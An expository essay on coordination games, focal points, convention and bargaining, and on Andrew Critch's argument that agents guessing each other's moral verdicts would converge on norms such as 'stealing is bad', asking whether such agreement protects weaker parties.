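# Whether reasoning about what others would accept leads to a common morality, and whether that morality protects the weak

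## Coordination, bargaining and three meanings of "what others would accept"

Some philosophers explain morality as terms that the people living under it would accept. *Convention* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts part of this idea's long history. Thomas Hobbes explained government as a contract that people make to leave a lawless state of nature. David Hume objected that contracts and promises need explaining too. He traced property, promising and government to conventions, which are ways of acting that each person follows because doing so benefits them while others do the same.

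A more recent argument concerns agents who may never meet or talk. Each asks what moral verdicts the others would give, knowing that the others are asking the same thing. Supporters expect these agents to settle on similar answers, much as two people who must find each other in an unfamiliar city both head for its best-known landmark. Critics reply that this agreement protects only those whose refusal would matter to somebody. Both sides use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and the dispute is hard to follow without a few of its concepts.

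### Coordination games

In a coordination game, people gain by fitting their choices together, and they can do so in more than one way. Suppose two friends, A and B, want to have dinner together. They can go to Luigi's or Fabio's, neither minds which, and they can't talk beforehand. In the table, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
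|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If both friends choose Luigi's, either one would drop from 1 to 0 by switching to Fabio's, so meeting at Luigi's is an equilibrium. Meeting at Fabio's is also an equilibrium, for the same reason. When the friends miss each other, either could have gained by choosing differently, so those two cells are not equilibria.

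The friends' only difficulty is that there are two equilibria. A should go to Luigi's if he expects B to go there. But B will go there only if she expects A to, so each has to form a view about what the other expects, and this reasoning can go on indefinitely because nothing in the payoffs ends it.

### Common knowledge

It would stop if the friends had common knowledge of where they were going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes this from mutual knowledge, which requires only that each person knows the fact. Each student may arrive at a class knowing the teacher will be late but thinking nobody else does. Once one of them says it aloud to the class, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

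The difference can change what people do, as an old puzzle shows. Several diners have eaten ribs, and exactly two of them have sauce on their faces. Nobody can see their own face, but everybody can see at least one messy face, so they all know that somebody is messy. The cook now announces that at least one person is messy, and says he will keep ringing a bell until every messy diner has wiped. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy diner then thinks, "If my face were clean, the other messy diner would have seen only clean faces, realised that the cook meant her, and wiped at once. She did not, so my face must be messy too." At the second ring both reach for a napkin. The announcement made a difference because, although both already knew that somebody was messy, neither had known that the other knew it.

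Real people do not form many levels of expectations about one another's expectations. The philosopher David Lewis, who gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), thought that we rarely hold expectations beyond about the fourth level. Later writers, including Ken Binmore and Richard Moore, have criticized his account of convention for requiring common knowledge.

### Focal points

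People often coordinate anyway. The economist Thomas Schelling tried a series of small puzzles on acquaintances and students and reported the results in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one, two people each name heads or tails and win a prize if their answers match. Thirty-six respondents said heads and 6 said tails, so two people drawn from the sample would have matched about three times in four, compared with half the time if they had tossed coins. In another puzzle, respondents had to tick one of sixteen squares, all hoping to tick the same one, and 24 out of 41 chose the upper left corner. When asked to write down any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1.

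In the best-known puzzle, two people must meet in New York City, but they have arranged no place and cannot communicate. An absolute majority of respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, though Schelling gave no exact count for this puzzle. They also had to guess the hour, and nearly all picked noon.

Schelling called such an answer a focal point, and many writers now call it a Schelling point. It is the option people choose when they must match each other without communicating, because each expects the others to find it obvious. It has to stand out, though it need not be the best option, and it helps a great deal if nothing else stands out in the same way. Schelling tested this with a map that showed one house and many crossroads, on which two people had to find each other. Eleven people went to the house and so all met, while the four who preferred crossroads went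 to four different ones.

These were informal tests on what Schelling called an unscientific sample, and the New York result depended on its time and place. In an interview with Aaron Steelman, *Thomas Schelling* (2005), he explained that he was teaching at Yale in the 1950s, when most male students in New England attended men's colleges and most female students women's colleges. Couples met in New York, and because their trains all came into Grand Central, they met at the information desk. When he put the question to students half a century later, they almost never gave that answer. Focal points come from a shared background, so two groups with different backgrounds may each agree perfectly among themselves and still fail to coordinate with each other.

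### Convention

Once people have solved a coordination problem, the same solution becomes the obvious choice next time. Lewis built his theory of convention on this. He defines a regularity in a group's behaviour as a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions. Everyone must also prefer that all conform if at least all but one do, and there must be an alternative regularity for which they would have the same conditional preference. All of this must be common knowledge. For example, each driver wants to drive on the right because the others do, and driving on the left would have worked as well.

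*Convention for One* (2026) still describes Lewis's account as arguably the received view in philosophy, though almost every clause of it has been criticized. Margaret Gilbert objected that it leaves out the "ought", since people think you should send a thank-you note after a dinner party even where few still do. Lewis had expected this kind of objection, and answered that conventions tend to become norms because someone who breaks one acts against other people's preferences as well as his own. Coordination might therefore lead to something like morality. But Lewis deliberately considered only situations where the parties' interests mostly coincide, and a weak party's worst troubles tend to arise where interests conflict.

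### Bargaining and the disagreement point

Suppose the friends in the dinner game now prefer different restaurants. Meeting at Luigi's is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, and meeting at Fabio's is worth 1 to A and 2 to B. Both meetings are still equilibria, and each friend would still rather meet at the restaurant they like less than eat alone, but they disagree about which equilibrium they want. If both can see the same coin, they can toss it to decide. They then always meet, and each averages 1.5, which is fair. But a friend in a stronger bargaining position doesn't have to agree to the toss.

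Game theorists treat the general case as a bargaining problem. It has three parts: the outcomes the parties could bring about by agreeing, the value of each outcome to each party, and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. A party that looks only to its own payoff will not accept terms worse for it than the disagreement point. That usually leaves a wide range of possible deals, and theorists have offered competing solutions to the problem of where the parties end up within it.

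Focal points play a part here too, even when the parties can talk as long as they like. Schelling noticed that long negotiations often end in a round number or an even split. One of his examples was the relief agency that the wartime Allies set up in the 1940s. The governments considered many formulas for sharing its costs and settled on about the simplest possible, one per cent of each country's national product, which was also the rule the United States wanted.

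### Three questions about one well

"Would others accept this?" can be a request to predict what others will say. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, an essay on moral agreement between agents with no shared history, takes the question this way. It defines the Schelling answer to a question as the most common answer a population would give if all of them were trying to give the most common answer and this were common knowledge. The essay also warns that a population converging on "this is good" is not the same as the thing being good.

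"What others would accept" can also mean what they would *agree to* in a bargain, given what each of them could get without an agreement. The answer then depends largely on what each could get without one, which is called the disagreement point.

"What others would accept" can also be about reasons, meaning the terms that nobody could *reasonably refuse*. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a theory of right and wrong around this idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In Scanlon's theory, whether a person can reasonably refuse depends on how serious their complaint against the terms is, compared with the complaints others would have against the alternatives. The power to walk away is not by itself a good reason to refuse.

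Suppose two neighbours share a well that gives 100 buckets a day. The strong neighbour owns a drill. If they cannot agree on how to divide the water, he will drill a borehole on his own land. This would give him 50 buckets a day, but it would lower the water and leave the weak neighbour only 10 from the old well. She has no drill and no other source. She has the larger household and needs 60 buckets a day. He needs 30 and puts the rest on his lawn.

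If strangers were asked how two neighbours should divide a well, and each tried to match the others' answers, they would probably say half each. When Schelling asked people to divide $100 into two piles in the same way as an unseen partner, 36 out of 41 split it evenly. The strangers might choose a different division if they knew the sizes of the two households, but with little information, an equal split is a good guess at what others will say.

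The neighbours themselves are unlikely to sign that. The disagreement point is 50 buckets for him and 10 for her, so an even split gives him no more than he could get by drilling. Any deal that leaves both of them better off must give her more than 10 buckets and fewer than 50, so she will agree to less than her household needs.

If the test is what no one could reasonably refuse, she has a serious complaint even against an even split, because it leaves her household without enough water while he sprinkles a lawn. Suppose instead that she gets 60 buckets and he gets 40, which covers his needs with 10 to spare. He can still say that he would have 50 if he drilled, but that describes what he is able to do to her, and it is a poor complaint against terms under which he loses a patch of grass. Others may weigh his side differently, perhaps because he owns the land and the drill, but they would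 have to argue that owning them gives him a claim to the water, not merely that he can take it.

An argument can easily switch from one of these questions to another. Even if everybody would call an even split fair, the strong neighbour might not agree to one. And if he agrees to a deal that is worse for his weaker neighbour, she may still have good reason to refuse it.

### Why agreement does not settle protection

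Reasoning about what others would accept leads to a common morality if it makes people's verdicts converge. Whether that morality protects the weak depends on what the verdicts are and whether anyone acts on them.

Everyone may follow a rule that leaves some people with nothing. The economist Robert Sugden described a rule under which people fight for what they already hold and give way when they don't hold it. It might well emerge where people often compete for the same goods and a fight would hurt both sides more than giving way. The rule is an equilibrium. Even people who hold nothing have reason to follow it, because breaking it would bring a fight that would hurt them more than giving way. A population could know this rule, expect each other to follow it and keep to it for generations.

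The pressure towards agreement may also weaken as the other party gets weaker. *Morality as “Coordination”, vs “Do-Gooding”*, an essay on the different things people mean by being moral, distinguishes harming one's own group or possible trading partners from harming powerless people who can neither trade nor collaborate. Restraint in the first two cases is in a group's interest because cooperation is valuable. Sparing the powerless depends on empathy or principle, and the essay suggests that groups mostly start doing so once they have surplus resources.

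None of this rules out a common morality that favours the weak. "Half each" would give the weak neighbour five times what she gets if the talks fail. But the strong neighbour can know that everyone would give this answer, give it himself when asked, and still fetch the drill rather than act on it.

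## The argument that agents guessing each other's moral verdicts will agree

The fullest statement of the convergence argument is *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch published in February 2026. Critch applies the idea of a Schelling answer to moral questions posed to the members of every plausible civilization, most of whom have never heard of one another. He argues that if each of them had to call stealing good or bad, and all were trying to give the same answer, most would say "bad".

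### Turning a question into a guessing game

Critch starts with a multiple-choice question, Q, and a population, P. He defines the Schelling version of Q, written S(P,Q), as the question of what P's Schelling answer to Q would be if its members answered separately, with little or no chance to communicate.

This is circular, because the right answer depends on what everyone expects the right answer to be. But the respondents can start by thinking about Q itself. Critch's example is "Is Asia big?" Someone who hears this without context may wonder what to compare Asia with. If she only has to match what other people say, she can be fairly sure the answer is yes. People answering an ordinary poll don't have this help, because each gives a personal opinion and has no reason to match anyone else.

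Critch then defines C(Q), the cosmic Schelling version of Q, as S(G,Q), where G includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilization. The members of G have no landmarks or history in common, but they all belong to civilizations that have survived and grown, and they can all reason about what that requires.

Nobody in G has to be playing the game. Critch thinks real beings could work out what they would all answer if they were trying to match, just as a woman on a cliff path can know, without falling, that she would drown if she fell.

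### What "good" and "bad" mean here

Beings from unrelated civilizations could hardly agree on a theory of goodness, so Critch assumes as little about goodness as he can. He relies only on the observation that, in most ordinary use, calling a behaviour "good" encourages it more than calling it "bad" does. He calls this encouragement asymmetry, and doesn't offer it as a definition of either word.

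Critch also limits his claim to pro tanto verdicts. In this sense, "lying is bad" means that lying counts against a plan, though the plan may still be worth carrying out. Two people can therefore agree that lying is bad but disagree about whether to lie to a border guard to save a refugee. Critch does not expect easy agreement about exceptions such as war, self-defence and emergencies.

The respondents have only two options, and whichever gets more than half the answers is the Schelling answer, even if it gets 50.1 per cent. Only an exact tie would leave the question without one, and Critch argues that exact ties are very unlikely. So someone who says that a Schelling answer *exists* is claiming very little. For a shared morality, one answer also has to win by a good margin, and the respondents have to be able to tell in advance which one it will be.

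### Stealing and trade

Critch's main example is stealing. He defines it in very general terms so that it would make sense to beings with no money, houses or pockets. In his definition, stealing means crossing the resource boundaries of an agent, or of a part of a larger system, that can coordinate with others. The thief acts without permission and predictably upsets expectations about who controls and possesses what. Critch excludes stable predation and parasitism because their patterns of control can be anticipated.

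Norms matter to the argument because they affect how many beings exist to answer. A civilization whose norms help it survive and grow will tend to have more members, so more of the population G will hold those norms. Critch gives special weight to norms that help at every scale, which he calls scale-invariantly adaptive. For example, a rule against theft can apply between two people, two towns or two civilizations, and at each level it helps hold together the larger group they form.

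His argument about stealing has five steps:

1. It is easy to make a case for norms against stealing. Anything that keeps plans, stores and boundaries needs some of them to stay as they are. Even a bacterium dies if its chemical pathways interfere with each other too much, and computer programs can crash if they ignore which memory belongs to which process. Most civilizations, weighted by population, therefore probably have some norm against stealing.
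2. It is hard to make a case for the opposite norm. Critch asks readers to imagine a civilization that openly holds that stealing is good, and not merely that it is sometimes excusable. Every part of it would have to guard its supplies against every other part, and long-term plans would rarely survive. The exceptions he can think of either have no separate parts that make plans of their own, or change what the word "stealing" means. Communal societies are not exceptions, since their members still need to know who may use what.
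3. This difference between the two cases is itself easy to notice.
4. Noticing it lets the respondents converge. Each can expect the others to see the short argument against stealing, and to expect everyone else to see it too.
5. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the cosmic Schelling answer.

The argument about survival would hold even if nobody were guessing. Guessing turns it into a prediction about what people will say. Critch thinks guessing also makes that prediction much firmer, through a feedback between confidence and willingness to guess that he calls the participation effect.

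He makes the same case for trade that helps each trader survive, grow or reproduce. Resources seldom start out where they are most useful, so some exchange almost always helps, and a civilization that discouraged all of it would have trouble feeding itself. Two traders can still harm a third party, which is one reason other considerations can outweigh the verdict in favour of trade.

### The general principle and a harder case

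Critch generalizes from these examples. Suppose there is a short, easily recognized argument that one of the two answers supports survival and coordination at growing scales, and no comparable argument for the opposite answer. If agents can also expect most others to see this, the argument can serve as a base case, and the respondents' reasoning about one another adds further support. That support need not reach everyone and could level off among those who recognize this line of reasoning more readily than a competing one.

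A short argument can also lead to the wrong answer. In Critch's example, 10 per cent of G would call something good for a simple reason, 20 per cent would call it bad for a simple reason, and 70 per cent would call it good for a reason that is very hard to follow. "Good" would win a plain poll by 80 to 20, but a respondent who can follow only the simple reasons sees twice as much support for "bad" and may well guess that. If the more successful civilizations are better at following hard reasons, "good" may still be the Schelling answer, and her guess would be wrong. Critch therefore doesn't rule out that a more complex argument could overturn even the verdict on stealing, though he suspects that attempts to build one usually fail.

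Critch's harder case is whether it is good or bad to punish a man for a loving sexual relationship with another man. He says the American Schelling answer is that punishing him is bad, and he would guess that the cosmic answer is the same, but he offers no short argument for this. Any intelligent being probably knows the difference between dead and alive, or between true and false, but "maleness", and much of what humans believe about sex, depends on the biology and history of one species. Human cultures have also given very different answers to this question. Majorities have often punished a minority in this way, so the weak could use a firmer verdict here than Critch's guess.

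### Recognizing a norm without following it

Critch's argument is about recognizing a norm, which means knowing that it is the Schelling answer. He distinguishes this from endorsing the norm (declaring that it is good) and adhering to it (acting on it).

The Schelling answer can differ widely from people's actual behaviour and norms. Critch describes communities he knew where everyone would have named "bad" as the expected answer about sex before marriage, though most people were having it. In a more extreme example, he imagines that 1 per cent of G follows a norm in favour of some behaviour and gains slightly from it, while nearly everyone else has no norm about it. That norm could still be the Schelling answer if it were easy to work out that it is more useful than its opposite.

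This led Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, to ask in the comments whether such a thing is a norm at all. Critch replied that he uses the word for any statement of the right form, however few people follow it. By that usage, the statement that one should eat three grams of uranium with applesauce on Tuesdays at 3.05 p.m. is a norm. He is fairly sure that almost every cosmic Schelling norm has some followers, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

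Critch accepts that aggressive civilizations probably do invade others and may gain by it. He claims only that invasion is Schelling-bad, for the same reasons as theft, applied to civilizations instead of individuals. He also thinks the cosmic norms would leave civilizations room for their own moral views.

Critch does say the result amounts to a limited kind of moral realism, the view that there are moral facts which don't depend on anyone's opinion. Once G is fixed, the Schelling answer is the same for whoever asks, and no single mind can change it. But it is still a fact about what minds would say, and he accepts that it doesn't close the gap between what is and what ought to be.

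### An earlier version, built on boundaries

Critch had made a looser version of the argument in his March 2023 essay *Acausal normalcy*. The essay starts from acausal trade, in which two civilizations that can never communicate each work out what the other wants and provide some of it, expecting the same in return. One might make beautiful paperclips for a civilization that values them, while that civilization gives some animals happy lives in return.

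Critch thought a civilization would do better to ask what the whole society of such civilizations would value or tolerate than to dwell on bargains with one imagined stranger. It could do this by writing out arguments, without simulating anyone. He cited Payor's lemma, a result in logic, to show that this kind of reasoning can finish. He expected common behaviour and shared ideals to reinforce each other, because what is common becomes a Schelling point for what is desirable, and vice versa.

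Critch thought the norms most likely to be shared were about respecting boundaries. He defined a boundary as whatever keeps two regions roughly separate in their effects on each other, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Examples of such norms range from "get my consent before entering my home" to, at the largest scale, the norm that aliens should get our consent before they visit. "Copy this season's fashions" is not about boundaries, and Critch thought this was why it seems shallower.

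*Acausal normalcy* puts off arguing for this in detail, and a later review called the claim somewhat plausible but far from clear, because few convincing mathematical models supported it. In the comments, a reader proposed reducing suffering as another candidate norm, since almost no moral philosophy opposes it except in special cases such as retribution. That norm would cover any creature that can suffer, whether or not it has a boundary that others notice.

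The stealing example came from the work on boundaries. Critch says he was trying to describe agents mathematically when he noticed that wherever agents persist, there are, "almost tautologically", tendencies to respect their boundaries. He then looked for an English word for taking things out of someone else's boundary and arrived at "stealing".

### Changing the question

The most common way for a society to approve of theft is to approve of stealing from outsiders. Critch expected this objection and wrote that such a society already treats stealing as bad among its own members but doesn't extend the norm to outsiders. It could still see that larger groups would need the same norm, and so recognize the Schelling answer without following it.

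One commenter on the essay accepted that the raiders would agree "stealing is bad" is the answer to Critch's question, but objected that they would find the question unnatural because it combines two different acts. If the question were split in two, the commenter argued, the raiders would expect "stealing from insiders is bad" and "stealing from outsiders is good" to be the Schelling answers.

Critch disagreed about the outsiders. He said theft between groups is still theft at the next scale up, where the groups belong to a larger system that can gain from trade or fall apart through internal strife. He conceded that the population might think it *better* to steal from outsiders than from insiders, perhaps because people deal with outsiders less often. He also conceded that some human groups do give the raiders' answer.

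A later commenter in the same exchange found the appeal to scale plausible but pointed out that laws are harder to enforce at larger scales, so tribes and nations may find it harder than individuals to break a habit of conflict. Critch's reply is persuasive for groups that trade regularly, since raids would do them a good deal of harm. It is weaker for groups that barely deal with each other, because there is not much of a larger system for theft to damage.

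Wei Dai doubted that everyone would find the question worth asking. He regularly shuts down the software agents that write code for him and reclaims their resources, and nobody calls it theft. A whole civilization might work this way, with countless agents all serving one central intelligence. It might hold that taking without asking is good, because waiting for permission wastes resources, or have no moral view on the matter. Critch replied that if someone constantly takes an agent's output, it may make more sense to count the two as one larger agent. He also insisted that he was only assuming for the thought experiment that everyone answers the same question, not making a claim about what real civilizations care about.

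That reply defends the definition of C(Q) but leaves open which Q to ask. The same population could have "stealing is bad" and "stealing from outsiders is good" as Schelling answers to different questions, and the method does not determine which answer should guide a decision about whether to raid outsiders.

### Changing the population

To introduce his game, Critch asks readers where they would try to meet someone in Paris if the phones were down, and he expects them to say the Eiffel Tower. A commenter who had lived in Paris for most of his life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, which is in the historic heart of the city and has a marker from which French road distances are measured. He then asked the chatbot Gemini Pro 3.1, which chose the Eiffel Tower when he asked in English and the square at Notre-Dame when he translated the question into French. He reported no repeated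 trials, so this is an anecdote, though it fits the way answers to Schelling's New York puzzle changed between generations of students.

Critch welcomed the example. He had included the population, P, in the definition so that people could compare populations, and he thinks much of the hard work of moral reasoning is balancing the answers of the different populations a person belongs to. Someone might be a Parisian, a European and a human being, with a different Schelling answer for each. He also describes a "terrestrial" Schelling-goodness for the inhabitants of Earth, which could be more specific than the cosmic kind.

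The cosmic population is meant to overcome these differences, but somebody still has to decide who is in it and how much each member counts. One commenter argued that if beings count in proportion to the resources they command, Critch gives too little weight to bacteria, and to lone agents that have consumed their home planets. The forum post *Coalition Dynamics as Morality* raises a related doubt about any morality derived from game theory. When players repeatedly meet in games where each is tempted to betray the other, they can enforce some very strange patterns of behaviour, so the best way to act depends heavily on which universe one is in.

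To make the choice less arbitrary, Critch suggests starting with any spread of possible minds, D, that seems suitably general. Each mind in D is asked what spread it would choose, and the answers are averaged to get a new spread, D′. The same step is then repeated with D′, and so on. If the spreads converge, the result may depend less on who chose D. Critch guesses, with more than 50% probability, that anyone who picks D in good faith will find "stealing is bad" to be the Schelling norm at every stage.

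A commenter worried that the process would lead to a much odder result, with agents who each think they are the whole population. Such an agent gives no weight to anybody else but receives weight from every other agent that includes it in the population, so averaging can only increase its share. Critch replied that civilizations do better when their members behave as though other people exist. That is a reason to expect few such agents at the start, but averaging would still favour any that exist.

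### Definitions and imagined aliens

Critch defines stealing as unpermitted and disruptive, which almost anyone would call bad. He anticipates the objection that this definition assumes his conclusion, and largely accepts it. He says the base case has to be nearly obvious, or diverse minds could not all be expected to find it. He is more interested in how agents, by reasoning about each other, get from an obvious point to a confident prediction of what everyone will answer.

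Other writers don't rely on agents guessing each other's verdicts. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI and the social contract, holds that, as long as cooperation remains mutually beneficial, any sufficiently intelligent social being is likely to adopt certain norms because cooperation and survival require them. *Eigenism* (2026), which proposes an ethics for humans and AI systems, cites Critch for the idea that norms which treat the parties symmetrically win broad support and so become "robust natural attractors". In all three works, the content of the norms comes from what cooperation requires, and guessing can only spread agreement about that content.

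A definition that everyone can accept may also fail to settle the actual dispute. Suppose the stronger of the two neighbours with one well drills on his own land, and the weaker neighbour's water drops to 10 buckets a day. They will disagree about whether he has crossed a boundary of hers, because he will say the borehole is his and she will say the water was partly hers. Both can agree that stealing is bad, and know that every civilization in the universe would say so, without getting any closer to deciding who owns the water.

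Another worry is that the imagined aliens are just versions of ourselves. Critch replies that he is asking what norms a civilization needs in order to function, not what aliens happen to like, and that theories of coordination and selection can help answer this. He also advises looking for cases where the cosmic answer would contradict local opinion. He tentatively suggests one, that it is probably Schelling-good to acknowledge that AI systems might have experiences that matter morally.

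This advice is sensible, but the essay offers little else like it. Its confident verdicts favour honesty, healing and trade, and oppose lying, stealing and killing. A reader would expect the same list whether the argument worked or Critch had projected human morality onto other civilizations. The review of *Acausal normalcy* pointed out that shared norms might depend on facts about the universe that nobody here has discovered. For example, most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals, and we might be breaking that norm without knowing it. Another commenter proposed that openness to new ideas would be a norm across civilizations, but said that personality research finds openness as a consistent trait only in Western, industrialized and rich societies.

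### Why anyone should act on the answer

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, where the essay appeared, said he didn't see what he was supposed to do with the concept. He wanted to act on his own morality, all things considered, which would sometimes mean going along with an obvious Schelling point and at other times pursuing his own interests. He also applied the method to the question of whether to follow it. He thought the population, if asked to choose between their own moral sense and the cosmic Schelling answer, would settle on their own moral sense, because the argument for it is simpler.

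Critch did not object to people acting on their all-things-considered moral judgment. He wanted them to consider cosmic norms among other things, but he would not argue hard that such norms outweigh the rest. His case for giving them some weight was practical. An agent that follows simple, widely recognizable norms has more potential partners and avoids the constant effort of treating others as enemies. Groups of humans are less likely to end up in needlessly destructive wars if they pay some attention to such norms, and he thought the same was true of humans and AI systems. Following these norms may also make Earth a better partner in the eyes of other civilizations, if we ever meet any.

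The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a parallel argument about a "cosmic host", meaning whatever beings have the most influence at the largest scale. As *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) sets it out, the host might want its norms followed even in regions it doesn't control, which would give everyone else a prudential reason to follow them. The argument also requires a way to find out what the host prefers, and Bostrom looks to a future superintelligence for this.

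These are good reasons for anyone who wants other people's cooperation or has cause to fear their judgement. The neighbour with the drill has reason to share the well if he expects to need help one day from her or from someone who will hear how he treated her.

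## How the recursion works and what it cannot supply

Someone who wants to match other people's answers has to ask what they will say, what they expect her to say, and what they think she expects them to say. Critch's argument works only if this chain of questions ends in an answer that most respondents can find. The chain can end in several ways, but each requires a starting point.

### Counting independent answers

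A group's majority verdict is somewhat predictable even before its members think about one another. Suppose each person in a group says "bad" with probability 0.6, independently of the others. In a group of 11, "bad" wins a majority about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 it wins about 98 per cent of the time.

A smaller lead needs a much larger group. If each person says "bad" with probability 0.51, a majority of a group of 101 will say so only about 58 per cent of the time, and it takes about 10,000 people to reach 98 per cent. The answers also have to be independent. If all 101 people learned their answer from the same teacher, asking all of them is little better than asking one.

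Counting makes the winner easier to predict, but it doesn't make people agree more. In the group of 101, about 40 people still say "good", and two people picked at random give the same answer only 52 per cent of the time. People have to take account of one another to agree more closely.

### The participation effect

In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch asks readers to compare three versions of the Paris meeting. In the first, you have lost your phone, and the person you are meeting may not know this. In the second, the phone networks are down across the city, and this is common knowledge between you. Critch guesses that most readers will feel much more confident about the Eiffel Tower in the second case. In the third, ten strangers join in, and all twelve of you try to go wherever the largest number will go. He expects confidence to rise again.

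Walking across Paris takes time, so someone who is unsure of the meeting place may not bother. In a larger group, each person can be more confident about which landmark the others will choose, and so is more willing to walk. Each also knows that the others are more willing, which makes the trip seem less risky and draws in more people. Critch says he has checked this participation effect by putting such questions to groups of strangers, but he reports no figures. He also thinks it partly explains how political movements and Silicon Valley fashions snowball.

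The feedback starts only if people are already confident enough. If most of them would stay home, anyone who foresees this has even less reason to go.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied this kind of tipping decades earlier in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He considered people who choose between two actions, such as joining a riot or staying out of it. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person would gain more than they lose by joining.

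Suppose each person in a crowd of 100 joins a riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the next person, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 were replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person would still riot but nobody would follow, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

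Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does, or to assume that the group was following norms its members had agreed on. This applies to moral agreement too. If everyone in a town condemns something, many of them may have joined in only once enough others had.

*Notes for a history of the critical mass model* contrasts Schelling's approach with Granovetter's. Schelling looked for levels of participation that would sustain themselves and found that there could be several. Granovetter asked which level a group would reach if it started from zero. A village where everybody shares water and a village where nobody does might both be stable, and the second might never start sharing, even if its people would be content to live under a rule that everybody shares.

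Granovetter's rioters can see how many others have joined, but Critch's respondents answer separately and have to predict the cascade. To do that reliably, they would need to know a lot about one another's thresholds, since a difference in one person's threshold can change the result.

Real groups may be less sensitive to such differences. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can reduce this sensitivity in Granovetter's model. In the second crowd, for example, one person joining on a whim would bring the number of rioters to two, enough to set off everyone else. A very obvious first answer would also help, because few people would then need much encouragement to give it.

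### Amplifying the first lean

A second feedback loop affects the answers themselves. Critch argues that when people can see that one option is slightly more likely to be chosen than the rest, it becomes much more likely, because those who want to match each other will all choose it.

He gives no formula for this, but it could work as follows. Suppose 60 per cent of people lean towards "bad", so the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Two people picked at random both say "bad" 36 per cent of the time and both say "good" 16 per cent of the time, so when they match, they match on "bad" about 69 per cent of the time. Someone who cares only about matching might now lean towards "bad" with that strength. This step squares the odds, and the table shows what happens when everyone repeats it.

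| | First lean | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer that starts ahead** | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| **Answer that starts behind** | 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% |

Real people may not reason in these steps, but the example shows how a modest lead can become near-unanimity in three rounds. The same process works for any answer. If 60 per cent of a population first lean towards "stealing from outsiders is good", three rounds take that answer to 96 per cent.

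Small errors at the start can grow just as fast. An answer that begins at 50.1 per cent reaches 98 per cent after ten rounds, while one that begins at 49.9 per cent falls to 2 per cent, so two respondents who start with nearly the same estimate could end up almost certain of opposite answers. Critch describes the recursion as a way of removing noise. It does so as long as the right answer stays ahead, but it amplifies the mistake if noise has put the wrong answer ahead.

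The content of the shared verdict therefore comes from the base case, the fact or first lean from which the reasoning starts. Strangers who know little about the two neighbours with one well will probably lean towards giving each half the water, and further reasoning will strengthen that lean. Strangers who grew up where water belongs to whoever digs for it may lean towards the neighbour with the drill. The same reasoning would then make them nearly unanimous in his favour.

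### When the simple argument is wrong

The danger in Critch's example of a misleading base case is clearer when each round squares the odds. In the example, 10 per cent say "good" and 20 per cent say "bad" for simple reasons, while 70 per cent say "good" for a complex one. A respondent who understands only the simple reasons starts with odds of 2 to 1 for "bad" and is 94 per cent sure of it after two rounds. A respondent who understands all three reasons starts with odds of 4 to 1 for "good" and ends up more than 99 per cent sure of that.

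Which of them is right depends on what the 70 per cent believe about each other. If they know how many of them there are, they can all answer "good" and win. But if each of them thinks that hardly anyone else has followed the complex argument, she will expect most people to go by the simple reasons and say "bad" to match them. An answer that only a fifth of the population believes could then win.

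This could matter a good deal to the weak. The argument for sparing someone who can retaliate is short, and almost anyone can expect others to see it, but the argument for sparing someone who can't may take longer to make, and people who accept it may doubt that others do.

Critch doesn't offer a proof, but he speculates that someone might one day use induction on the length of arguments to show that longer ones don't overturn a simple verdict. The inductive step would show that if no argument up to a given length overturns the verdict, no slightly longer one does either.

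### How deep the reasoning has to go

Economists use level-k models to describe people who, as Lewis expected, reason only a few levels deep about one another. A level-0 player chooses by instinct or at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player the best response to level-1 players, and so on.

In some games the number of levels matters a lot. Suppose everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player picks about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. Each further level lowers the number, but it reaches 0 only with infinitely many levels.

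A matching game is much easier. If 60 per cent of level-0 players say "bad", a level-1 player who wants to match them says "bad" too. So does a level-2 player, who expects level-1 players to say it, and so does everyone at a higher level. One step of reasoning is enough, which helps Critch's argument because his respondents don't all have to be good at thinking about what others think.

But they do have to imagine the same level-0 players. A Parisian who pictures other Parisians acting on instinct will go to Notre-Dame, and a tourist who pictures other tourists will go to the Eiffel Tower. More levels of reasoning will not bring them together unless one of them considers the other's background.

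Critch discusses a similar difficulty when he asks how long a respondent should think before answering. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, he imagines someone who can predict the answers of only 10 per cent of the population, and finds that nine-tenths of that group would say "stealing is bad". If this was easy to work out, she can expect others to have noticed the same pattern and been guided by it. She then thinks she can predict a larger share of people, and becomes more confident. Critch compares stopping at this point to setting off towards a landmark, because she is committing to a guess.

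The argument is weak where it generalises from the 10 per cent to everyone else. The people whose answers she can predict are likely to think like her, so they are a poor sample of a population that is supposed to include every kind of mind.

### Payor's lemma

Many people support a norm only if others do too. If everyone says "I will if you will", it isn't obvious that anyone will start. A result in mathematical logic shows that a group like this can reach full support without anybody going first.

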